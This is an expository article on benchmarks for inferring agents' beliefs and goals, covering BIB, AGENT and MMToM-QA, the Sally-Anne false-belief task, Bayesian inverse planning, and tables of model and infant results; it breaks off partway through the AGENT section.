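# Benchmarks for joint inference of agents' beliefs and goals

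## What the test has to separate

Benchmarks for joint inference of beliefs and goals test how well a computer model can explain behavior. Each item shows an agent, such as a person searching a simulated kitchen or a colored shape crossing a grid, and the model has to infer what the agent wants, what the agent believes, or both. Behavior alone often doesn't settle either question. Someone who walks to the fridge may want wine and think there is wine in it, or may want an apple and think the apples are there.

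Three benchmarks cover most of the subject. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns experiments on infants into tests of whether a model recognizes an agent's goals and preferences. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) does something similar with animated 3D scenes, and adds obstacles that the observer cannot see and differences in effort. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds beliefs. Its items pair a video and a text about a person looking for things at home with a question about what the person wants or thinks.

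### Beliefs, goals and the Sally-Anne task

Inferring an agent's beliefs and goals depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain or predict what they do. A goal is the state of the world an agent is trying to bring about, which in these benchmarks usually means getting a particular object. A belief is what the agent takes to be true of the world, and a false belief is one that doesn't match how the world is.

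False beliefs have a special place in the study of theory of mind because they are cases where what a person believes doesn't match reality. Wimmer and Perner created the classic test in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave. Somebody then moved the object, and the children had to point to where the character would look for it on returning. According to the study's abstract, as given on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3-to-4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of 4-to-6-year-olds and 86% of 6-to-9-year-olds.

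The best-known version uses two dolls and comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. Anne moves it to her box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally thinks the marble is still there. If Anne had not moved the marble, a child could have answered correctly by pointing to where it was, without considering what Sally thinks. The experimenters also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, to tell a failure to understand Sally from a failure to follow the story.

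Every child answered those two control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of the 20 autistic children failed both. All 16 pointed to where the marble really was, so they were answering from the actual state of the world rather than guessing at random.

Passing is harder to interpret than failing. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments that add a third box, which is always empty. Four- and five-year-olds then chose the correct box half the time and the irrelevant empty one the other half. The researcher Fabricius concluded that the two-box version does not test theory of mind at all, because a child who merely expects the character to get it wrong has only one wrong place to point to. That conclusion may go too far, since Baron-Cohen and colleagues moved the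 marble to the experimenter's pocket on their second trial, leaving two empty places to choose between, and most of the typically developing children still passed. But the worry about two-option tests is fair, and it applies to machines as much as to children.

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) created an early version of the Sally-Anne test for machines in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*. They wrote thousands of short stories and kept the control questions. In some stories Sally stays and sees the move, so a program that always answers with the object's first location fails. They counted a model as successful only if it exceeded 95% accuracy across all the tasks, and none of the four neural networks they tried met that standard.

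In all of these tasks, though, Sally clearly wants her marble. The child or program has to predict her action from that goal and what she saw. The benchmarks for joint inference instead require working back from an action to the mental states that produced it, which introduces the ambiguity.

### One action, many explanations

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a woman who takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe when a shorter one exists. The shorter route passes a donut shop, so she may be avoiding temptation, or she may just be walking carelessly. If a noodle shop in the neighborhood is closed today, and she may or may not know this, she may instead have wanted noodles, set off for the noodle shop, and had to settle for the cafe.

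Her path is evidence of how much she likes noodles, but how strong that evidence is depends on what she believed. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the path makes most sense if she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, she had no reason to go there however much she likes them, so the path is no evidence either way. An observer therefore can't settle her preference before considering her belief.

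An observer who assumes that a person knows the facts will misjudge the person whenever the person is wrong about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how this happens when a computer learns what someone wants from their choices. A person watches two short clips of a robot on a grid and picks the better one. The person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore picks the clip in which the robot heads left. The learning program interprets this choice using the correct map, as if the person had it too. On that map, heading left doesn't bring the robot closer to the treasure, so the program infers that the person values something at the left end of the grid.

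To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy propose representing beliefs separately from the reward. They score each clip as the reward collected so far plus an estimate of what the person expects to follow from the clip's last position. The mistaken belief about the grid then affects that estimate, and the reward still describes what the person wants. They prove that this works for a broad class of preferences, provided the person's choices between clips agree with their preferences over the futures they imagine.

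### From mental states to actions, and back

Researchers usually handle the ambiguity by modeling how a mind produces behavior, then inferring which belief and goal would have made the observed actions sensible. This approach is called inverse planning, after Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

In the forward half, the agent sees part of the world and updates its beliefs. Its beliefs and goal together determine its action, which changes what it can see next. Researchers formalize this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of someone who makes decisions step by step with an incomplete view of the situation. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the effects of those actions, the reward for reaching the goal, and what the agent can observe from each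 state. Partial observability is important because an agent that always saw everything could not be wrong about the world, so the model would not need to include beliefs.

A belief in such a model is a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be, for example 70% that the wine is in the fridge and 30% that it is in the cabinet. Actions are probabilistic too. The agent usually does what best serves its goal given its belief, but sometimes does something else, so one odd step does not rule out an explanation completely. (How far it is safe to assume that agents act sensibly is a separate problem.)

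Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The left side is the joint posterior, the probability of each pair of goal and belief after the observer has seen the actions. The right side multiplies the probability that an agent with that goal and belief would take those actions by the probability of the pair before the actions were seen. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every pair and rescales the results to add up to 1.

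Real behavior comes in sequences, and beliefs change along the way. Jin and colleagues therefore use a longer form, with two factors for every time step t:

P(g, b | s, a) ∝ P(g) · P(b₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | g, bₜ) · P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Here g is the goal, b₀ the belief at the start, bₜ the belief at step t, sₜ the state of the world and aₜ the action. π(aₜ | g, bₜ) is the probability that a person with goal g and belief bₜ takes action aₜ. P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ) is the probability of the current belief given the previous belief and the current state of the world.

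### Wine or an apple

This example simplifies an item in MMToM-QA and uses invented probabilities. James wants either wine or an apple, and he believes that what he wants is in either the fridge or the cabinet. The four pairs of goal and belief start out equally likely. The fridge actually contains apples but no wine, and the wine is in the cabinet.

James walks to the fridge. A person does this with probability 0.9 if they believe their target is in the fridge, and 0.1 if they believe it is in the cabinet. He opens the fridge, looks in and closes it without taking anything. There are apples in the fridge, so a person who wants an apple does this with probability only 0.05, compared with 0.95 for a person who wants wine.

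| James wants | He believed it was in | At the start | After the walk to the fridge | After he closes it empty-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | the fridge | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| wine | the cabinet | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| an apple | the fridge | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| an apple | the cabinet | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

After James walks to the fridge, the observer still considers the two possible goals equally likely. The observer has learned that James probably expects to find his target in the fridge, but nothing about what the target is. When James closes the door, the probability that he wants wine rises to 0.95. The most probable single explanation, at about 0.86, is that he wants wine and falsely believed it was in the fridge.

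Goal and belief are more entangled than they appear in the table, because "his target" is a different object in different rows. Suppose that James's beliefs about whether there is wine in the fridge and whether there are apples start out independent. If he wants wine, the walk raises the probability that he thought there was *wine* in the fridge to 0.9. If he wants an apple, that probability stays at 0.5. Averaged over the two goals, it is 0.70 after the walk. When he then closes the door, wine becomes the likely goal, and the probability that he had expected wine rises to 0.88. Joint inference means that an action like closing the door, which in this model depended only on what he wanted, can also change the estimate of what he had believed.

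An observer who assumes that James knows where everything is does much worse. This observer considers only two explanations. Either James wants an apple and is going to the fridge, or he wants wine and should be going to the cabinet. The walk makes the observer 90% sure that James wants an apple. The closed door brings the probability of wine back up to only 68%, and the observer has to treat the walk to the fridge as a slip.

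### The food-truck experiment

Whether people reason this way is an empirical question. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), a conference paper, set out a computational account of joint attribution. Later benchmark builders cite the fuller experiment in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017).

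Participants watched short animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots and three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, so at least one truck is always missing. In a typical scenario, the student can see the Korean truck from his office door but can't see the far spot, which is behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, goes round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean. People judge that he likes Mexican best, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. He passed up the Korean truck to check the far spot, so he was hoping for something he liked better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he must have been hoping for Mexican and thought that truck might be there.

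The researchers created 78 scenarios by varying the trucks present, the building layout, the starting point and the path. They set aside five in which no rational student would have behaved as shown. Seventeen people from an MIT subject pool took part, and the analysis covers 16. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck (the paper calls these his "desires") and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers compared the average ratings with the outputs of a model that inverts a POMDP and three rival models.

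| Model | Correlation with people's desire ratings | Correlation with people's belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (joint inference) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| "TrueBelief": the agent knows the world | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| "NoCost": walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| "MotionHeuristic": movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

These figures are for the 73 individual scenarios. When the researchers averaged over the seven basic scenario types, the full model's correlations rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

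The TrueBelief row matters most for joint inference. This model cannot represent a mistaken student, so it was bound to fail on beliefs. It also did clearly worse at matching human judgments of desires, because leaving out beliefs makes the estimate of what people want less accurate. The program with the correct map made the same error.

Other parts of the result are weaker than the headline correlations. Desire ratings differed mainly between the seven types of scenario, and within a type the full model's predictions had no detectable relation to them (a partial correlation of 0.07). The high correlation for desires therefore comes almost entirely from predicting differences between the types, rather than the effects of small changes in layout. The model did somewhat better on belief ratings within a type, with a partial correlation of 0.28. But the MotionHeuristic, which uses fitted weights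 on the direction the student moved and represents no mental states, matched the full model on beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions bunched into two clusters. Even so, its performance is a reason to be cautious about treating a good score as evidence of a theory of mind.

In a second experiment, the movement-cue heuristic was a much poorer substitute for tracking what the agent must have seen. The 176 participants saw only the agent's path and, knowing its order of preference, had to infer where three food carts stood. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for movement cues and 0.63 for TrueBelief.

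By joint inference, Baker and colleagues mean that conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other. People need not hold every combination in mind at once; they might guess at a desire, revise the belief, and then revise the desire again. The experiment measures agreement with other people's judgments, which may be wrong about the agent. It is also small. Gandhi and colleagues note that such evaluations offered fewer than 100 sample episodes, too few to test systems that have to learn from data. Benchmarks needed far more items and a simpler scoring method than correlating judgments made on a sliding scale.

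### Surprise ratings and two-option questions

BIB and AGENT use violation of expectation, a method from research on infants, who cannot answer questions but look longer at events they didn't expect. A trial opens with familiarization, one or more clips that show how an agent usually behaves. The test clip then continues in a plausible or an implausible way. In Woodward's 1998 study, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach to the left for a ball rather than for a bear. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer if the hand went left again, to the bear, than if it followed the ball to its new position. The reach to the bear looks more like the earlier reaches but makes less sense if the hand's owner wants the ball. Designers choose such pairs so that an observer who judges by appearance gets the wrong answer.

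Models have no looking time to measure, so researchers need another measure of surprise. Gandhi and colleagues have the model predict what comes next in the clip and use its largest error. Shu and colleagues compare the model's predicted path with the agent's actual path. The score is pairwise accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which the model's surprise is higher for the implausible clip. Chance is 50%, and the size of the difference in surprise doesn't affect the score.

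In MMToM-QA, the model gets the video, the text or both, and picks the more likely of two statements, such as that James has been trying to get wine and that he has been trying to get an apple. Jin and colleagues wrote the options so that neither is certain but one clearly has the higher posterior probability. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

Questions in words can ask about beliefs directly, which is hard to do with a surprise rating, but they can also reveal the goal. A belief question in MMToM-QA begins by stating it: if she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? Jin and colleagues describe their questions as requiring joint inference because each asks about one mental state conditioned on the other. The model behind the questions does require it, but a reader who has been told the goal needs only the probabilities of the beliefs given that goal, and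 never has to weigh rival goals against each other. In the wine example, this reader would only have to find the 0.9, not fill in the whole table.

The three benchmarks also differ in what the observer can see and whether the agent can be wrong. In BIB, the whole scene is in view. In AGENT, a wall may block the observer's view of an obstacle, but what the agent knows is never uncertain. The agent can be wrong only in MMToM-QA.

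| | BIB | AGENT | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and preferences | vary | vary | vary |
| Effort and obstacles | vary, in full view | vary, sometimes out of the observer's sight | no questions about them |
| Agent's beliefs | fixed, no false beliefs | fixed, no false beliefs | vary: true, false or updated |
| Format | surprise ratings | surprise ratings | two-option questions |

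## Testing goals when nothing is hidden: the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

BIB simplifies the inference problem by holding belief constant. Agents in its videos have the whole scene open to them, so an observer who assumes that an agent knows where everything is makes no mistake. The joint posterior over goals and beliefs shrinks to a posterior over goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

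The first neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tried failed even at this smaller problem, because the same movements can still fit more than one goal.

### A grid world seen from above

Each video shows a 10 × 10 grid from overhead, with plain colored shapes as agents and objects and black bars as barriers. The style goes back to Heider and Simmel's 1944 animation, in which viewers see a large triangle chasing a smaller triangle and a circle. Because the shapes are simple, a program can generate thousands of videos, and the difficulty lies in reasoning about agents rather than in vision.

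An episode consists of eight familiarization trials and one test trial. For each of five tasks, Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes, each with a plausible and an implausible ending.

Models also get 28,000 training episodes of four kinds. In 10,000 of them, an agent travels to a single object. In another 10,000, two objects lie right beside the agent, which consistently picks the same one. In 4,000, a new agent replaces the old one partway through. In the last 4,000, a green barrier shuts the agent in, and the agent gets out by putting a key in a lock.

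None of these is a test task. A model can learn from them that agents cross the grid to reach objects and that agents have favorites, but it never sees an agent cross the grid to reach a favorite, so it has to combine the two. The training episodes also contain only plausible endings, so a model can't learn from examples how to tell plausible clips from implausible ones.

Gandhi and colleagues measured surprise by the largest single error in a clip because averaging the error over the whole clip gave their models consistently lower scores.

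### When the objects swap places

The preference task adapts Woodward's study of infants watching a hand reach for a ball or a bear. Suppose the agent prefers a blue object to a red one. In all eight familiarization trials, the agent starts from the same place and goes to the blue object, which is roughly on the left, while the red object is roughly on the right. These trials fit equally well with the agent wanting the blue object and with it wanting to go left.

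The test trial reuses two object positions from one of the familiarization trials but swaps the objects. The agent goes right to blue along a new path in the plausible clip, and left to red along its usual path in the implausible one. A model that has learned that the agent prefers blue assigns more surprise to the implausible clip and gets the pair right. A model that has learned that the agent goes left gets every pair wrong and scores close to 0%. A model that always predicts a move to the nearer object scores about 50%, because Gandhi and colleagues arranged the positions so that the preferred object is not consistently nearer or farther.

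Scores below 50% therefore mean that a model has learned something definite but wrong from the familiarization.

### Agents, walls, keys and detours

The multi-agent task tests whether a model ties a preference to the agent that showed it. Buresh and Woodward (2007) found that 9- and 13-month-olds looked longer when a person reached for a toy that person had earlier passed over, but not when a different person reached for it. In BIB, a familiar agent going to its nonpreferred object should be more surprising than a newcomer going there. An observer that has learned only which object gets visited will be equally surprised by both.

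In the inaccessible-goal task, the agent goes to its nonpreferred object in both clips. In one clip, barriers surround the preferred object, so the choice makes sense. Because the choice is the same in both clips, the model has to notice the reason for it. Scott and Baillargeon (2013) showed 16-month-olds two identical objects, one in a container with a lid and one in a container without. The infants expected a person to reach for the object in the open container.

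Sommerville and Woodward (2005) found that 12-month-olds understand pulling a cloth as a way to get the toy on it. BIB's version is the instrumental-action task. During familiarization, a green barrier blocks the object, so the agent fetches a key, opens the lock and then goes to the object. An observer might learn only the routine of going to the key first and then the object. Some test trials therefore remove the barrier or place it where it blocks nothing, which makes going to the key implausible. Other trials compare the agent going to the key when the barrier blocks the object and when it does not, to detect the opposite shortcut of always predicting a direct move to the object.

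The efficiency task comes from Gergely and colleagues' 1995 experiment, in which 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. When the experimenters took the obstacle away, infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped. BIB's agent likewise repeats a detour it no longer needs. The detour clip lasts longer than the clip of a direct path, so a second version moves the goal object closer in the detour clip to make the two journeys take equal time. A third version shows pointless detours by two agents, one that has always moved efficiently and one that has wandered from the start. Only the efficient agent's detour should be surprising, according to the benchmark's answer key.

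### What the first models learned

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks as baselines. BC-MLP and BC-RNN use behavior cloning, which means they learn to predict an agent's next move from examples of its moves. BC-MLP receives the eight familiarization trials as an unordered sample of positions and moves, while BC-RNN processes them in sequence. The third network, Video-RNN, predicts the next frame of the video. All three compress the familiarization trials into a short numerical summary of the agent, following ToMnet, a 2018 network built to predict agents' actions from their past behavior.

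| Task (pairwise accuracy, %) | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: same path as before | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: equal time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
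| Instrumental: irrelevant barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

On the preference task, BC-MLP scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had learned where the agent goes rather than which object it goes to. The other two models scored at chance because in about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. They had done well on the preference episodes in training, where both objects lay next to the agent. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the part of the network that summarizes the agent could not handle the longer journeys in the test episodes.

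The models were nearly perfect at predicting short paths, the result that looks most like an understanding of rational action. But the two recurrent models, BC-RNN and Video-RNN, predicted a short path almost regardless of whether the agent had been wandering. They had learned that shapes in this world take short paths and applied that to every agent.

Scores on the instrumental task also differ by version. The models predict a direct move to the object, which is right when there is no barrier and wrong when a barrier blocks the way. Averaging the three versions gives scores of 67% to 80%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding. Even the moderate scores on inaccessible goals can be explained without assuming that the models learned which object the agent prefers. A model that has learned only that agents go to objects and can't pass through walls has one possible destination when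 the preferred object is walled off and two when it isn't, so its error is smaller in the first case.

### Eleven-month-olds and the same videos

BIB's expected answers are based on infant studies that used hands, toys and puppets. When Gandhi and colleagues published the benchmark, nobody had shown its videos to infants. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that did so over Zoom. In the main experiment, 58 eleven-month-olds took part in 288 sessions, and 32 of the infants completed everything. Each clip froze on its last frame until the infant looked away for two seconds, and an experimenter who didn't know which clip was playing timed the looking. The researchers split the benchmark into six tasks by treating inefficient agents separately.

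| Task | Did infants look longer at the implausible clip? | p-value | Explanation the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | yes | 0.049 | infants attribute goals to objects, not places |
| Efficient agent | yes | 0.008 | infants expect efficient movement |
| Multi-agent | no, if anything the reverse | 0.071 | the newcomer itself drew attention |
| Inaccessible goal | no | 0.891 | the new walls looked like a new place |
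| Inefficient agent | no clear difference | 0.119 | some infants expect efficiency by default |
| Instrumental action | no | 0.853 | infants had no experience with the key |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no real tendency either way. Researchers usually require less than 0.05.)

Infants therefore behaved as predicted on two of the six tasks. The preference result barely passes the threshold, though a smaller first experiment with 24 sessions per task found the same thing. The four failures don't show that infants lack the abilities tested, since earlier studies with richer displays found most of these abilities. In the multi-agent task, for example, the newcomer appears only in the clip meant to be unsurprising, whereas the original study had a newcomer in both clips.

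The failures change how to interpret a model's score. On four of the six tasks, a model that scores 99% agrees with the benchmark's designers, but nobody has shown that it agrees with infants. Gandhi and colleagues had anticipated part of this difficulty, noting that infant studies compare the average looking times of groups, so there is no infant score of 100% for a model to match.

Inefficient agents are the most awkward case. According to the answer key, an observer should have no expectations about an agent that has always moved inefficiently. Earlier studies of infants have produced conflicting results on this. Stojnić and colleagues found no reliable difference between infants' reactions to efficient and inefficient agents, and they conclude that infants expect both to move efficiently in a new setting. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the reactions are the same, but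 if the conclusion is right, infants' expectations don't match the answer key.

The same researchers put infants' looking times and the three baseline networks' prediction errors on a common scale and compared them. The networks' distance from the infants ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical model with no expectations came closer, at 0.143. This comparison favors the hypothetical model because infants showed no clear expectation on most tasks, but the networks also differed confidently from infants on the tasks where infants did have expectations.

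### A Bayesian solution

Inverse planning, the approach behind the food-truck model, handles almost all of BIB. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents HBToM, a model that describes each agent by two unknowns, its preferences among objects and its efficiency. The model is hierarchical because these unknowns carry over from trial to trial, while the agent's goal is chosen afresh each time. HBToM infers the agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight familiarization trials and uses them to predict the ninth.

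A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose the observer initially considers every strength of preference between blue and red equally likely, and can always tell which object the agent is trying to reach. After eight trips to blue, the probability that the agent's next goal is blue is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. One of the model's measures of surprise is how much its estimate of the goal changes during the test clip.

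| Test clip | Probability that the goal is red, before the agent moves | After it arrives | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent goes to blue | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Familiar agent goes to red | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| New agent goes to red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Familiar agent goes to red, blue is walled off | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same quantity gives the right order for the preference, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks. A newcomer starts at 0.5 because the model has no evidence about it. When blue is walled off, the model removes it from the options before predicting, so a trip to red is no surprise.

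Efficiency enters through the rule by which the agent picks its moves:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The number β is the agent's efficiency. If one move leads to a route two straight steps longer than another, an agent with β = 2 picks the better move about 55 times as often, and an agent with β = 0 picks both equally often. Eight trials of wandering lower the estimate of β, so a pointless detour on the ninth trial hardly changes it, while the same detour after eight efficient trials changes it a lot.

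Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measure the shift in the goal estimate, the shift in the efficiency estimate and how badly the model explains any single observation. They convert each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiply the three, so a clip that is surprising in one respect is surprising overall. The model scored 99.7% on preference, 99.2% on multi-agent, 99.7% on inaccessible goals, 98.5% on instrumental actions and 96.0% on efficiency.

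Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a lot into the model. It receives a symbolic description of the scene instead of the video, along with the rules of movement, what a key does to a lock, and a planner that computes the best route to any goal. Its rule for dropping unreachable objects nearly gives the answer to the inaccessible-goal task. They also used synthetic data to tune the weights that convert surprise into plausibility. The model infers only which object the agent likes and how efficiently it moves, using eight trials.

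Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, left HBToM out of their comparison for these reasons, and objected in particular that the synthetic data resemble the test set. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how much a system can learn from BIB's training episodes, but it matters less if the aim is to find which concepts are enough for the tasks. The need for a symbolic description may also be less of a limit than it seems, because a variant that first extracted the symbols from 3D scenes performed similarly on another version of the benchmark. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left measuring the contribution of each form of surprise to future work, so their paper doesn't show which part of the design accounts for the score.

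### Models that learn from the videos

Three later neural networks improved on the baselines, each on different tasks. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a video transformer, a network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. IRENE, by Bortoletto and colleagues, combines a transformer with a network that represents the scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. IRENE takes the objects from the data files that accompany the videos. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained a simpler transformer to predict the next frame from pixels.

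| Task (pairwise accuracy, %) | HBToM | Video transformer | IRENE | Next-frame transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| Efficiency: same path as before | 94.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| Efficiency: equal time | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
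| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 97.9 |
| Instrumental: irrelevant barrier | 97.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 99.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 21.4 |

The video transformer was the first learned model to do well on preference. Hein and Diepold tested which parts of the familiarization it relied on by deleting pieces and seeing how its predictions changed. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential piece came from the last two frames, which is reasonable because the agent reaches its object there. But the model gained almost nothing from seeing the choice repeated, since it did almost as well with one familiarization trial as with eight.

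Its good instrumental scores are less convincing. In 47% of cases it predicted, at least in part, that the agent's first step would land on the key, even when the key was far across the grid. In the training episodes the key was always right beside the agent. It also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish toward the end of the clip with no key in the lock, because in training the barrier had always vanished by then. Li and colleagues' transformer similarly tended to predict that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. This probably explains its 21.4% score on blocking barriers, where the agent has farther to travel than in training.

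The video transformer got its worst score, 34.1%, because its prediction error was higher when an agent that had always wandered took a detour than when an efficient agent did. This may be its most infant-like result. Hein and Diepold point out that expecting every agent to be efficient is closer to what the eleven-month-olds did, but they don't claim that the model did so for the same reasons. Its later layers hardly distinguished the two kinds of agent, and the extra error probably arose because its training included no inefficient agents.

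IRENE scores 74.9% on the multi-agent task, the best result of any learned model on that task, and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can bind preferences to specific agents. That is hard to accept because IRENE scores only 48.5% on the basic preference task. When the two clips differ only in which agent goes to the nonpreferred object, a model could pass by reacting to the change of agent, without knowing what either agent likes. One of their own variations is consistent with this. When they restricted the scene graph to relations between neighboring objects, the network lost track of most obstacles and its accuracy on the simplest efficiency task fell to 31.7%, but its accuracy on the multi-agent task, which should be subtler, rose to 98.2%.

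Bortoletto and colleagues also retrained IRENE on every combination of the four training tasks. Without the episodes about keys and locks, its average on the instrumental tasks rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. A model that hasn't learned about barriers ignores them, which is correct in two of the three versions, so its average can improve even though it lacks the relevant knowledge.

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) offers a general explanation for such failures. It contrasts infants, who acquire core concepts early and build on them, with networks that learn a whole task at once. BIB's training set was meant to encourage networks to learn more like infants by presenting the parts of the task separately, but so far the networks have mostly picked up regularities in those parts.

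All these systems were built or trained for BIB. General-purpose models that accept images and text are harder to compare with them, because a model that answers in words gives no frame-by-frame prediction error. A tester would have to ask it which clip is more plausible, which is a different test. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) questions models in words using IntentBench, which combines cartoons from infant research and from AGENT with ambiguous real-world scenes. IntentBench scores measure how well models read intentions in general, not how well they would do on BIB's controlled pairs.

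### What full visibility gains and costs

Errors are easier to trace when nothing is hidden. If a model wrongly predicts that an agent will go to red, the error must lie in its estimate of the agent's goal, route or habits, not in its estimate of where the agent believes blue is. The control trials can often show which of the three is wrong.

The arrangement depends on the observer assuming that the agent already knows what is behind the walls, which is never made explicit in the videos. In the food-truck experiment, a building hid a parking spot from the student, and he walked around it to see what was there. A BIB agent also walks around walls, but the observer has to assume that it isn't searching. Stojnić and colleagues infer that infants did assume this, since the infants expected agents to head efficiently for objects behind obstacles. The infants seem to have treated the walls as blocking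 movement but not sight.

BIB's larger limitation is that it can't test beliefs at all. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that it covers what agents intend but not what they perceive or believe, and they name a benchmark for beliefs as the natural next step.

Li and colleagues, including two of BIB's creators, used the same kind of grid to test reasoning about beliefs. They added two rooms and gray screens that block an agent's view. An agent learns that its goal object is in one room, and a second agent then moves the object to the other. In the true-belief task, the first agent sees the move. In the false-belief task, it is away during the move, so it should search the original room when it returns, just as Sally looks in her basket.

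Their transformer scored 97.5% on true beliefs and 2.4% on false ones because it almost always predicted that the agent would go to the object's actual location. Averaging the two scores would give about 50%, which would look like guessing. Li and colleagues note that the model may have failed to represent the agent's belief, or may never have learned that the screens block the agent's view.

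## Testing preferences, costs and hidden obstacles: AGENT

BIB tests whether a model can tell which object an agent prefers, but not how strong the preference is. AGENT (named for action, goal, efficiency, constraint and utility) adds preference strength by making some objects harder to reach than others. It also hides part of the scene from the observer but not from the agent.

Shu and colleagues made the videos in ThreeDWorld, a 3D simulator. The agent, a simple shape such as a cone, crosses a room to reach an object, sometimes with walls, ramps, platforms, chasms, bridges or doors in the way. The benchmark has 8,400 short videos (9,240 according to the team's conference poster), grouped into 3,360 trials: 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. The test trials form 480 pairs. Each pair has the same familiarization, followed by a plausible ending in one trial and an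 implausible ending in the other. As in BIB, the training videos have only plausible endings.

Ties count as errors, so a model that gives every clip the same rating scores zero rather than 50%.

### Four scenarios, thirteen trial types

| Scenario | Familiarization | Plausible ending | Implausible ending | Trial types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | The agent goes to one of two objects | It goes to the same object | It goes to the other object | Four, with equal or unequal obstacles |
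| Action efficiency | The agent gets past an obstacle to an object | Its path suits the new scene | It repeats the old path | Five: the obstacle is gone, out of the way, smaller, of another kind, or where the old path would pass through it |
| Unobserved constraints | The agent makes a detour, partly behind a screen | The screen falls and an obstacle explains the detour | The screen falls and nothing explains the detour | Two: no obstacle, or one that didn't call for that path |
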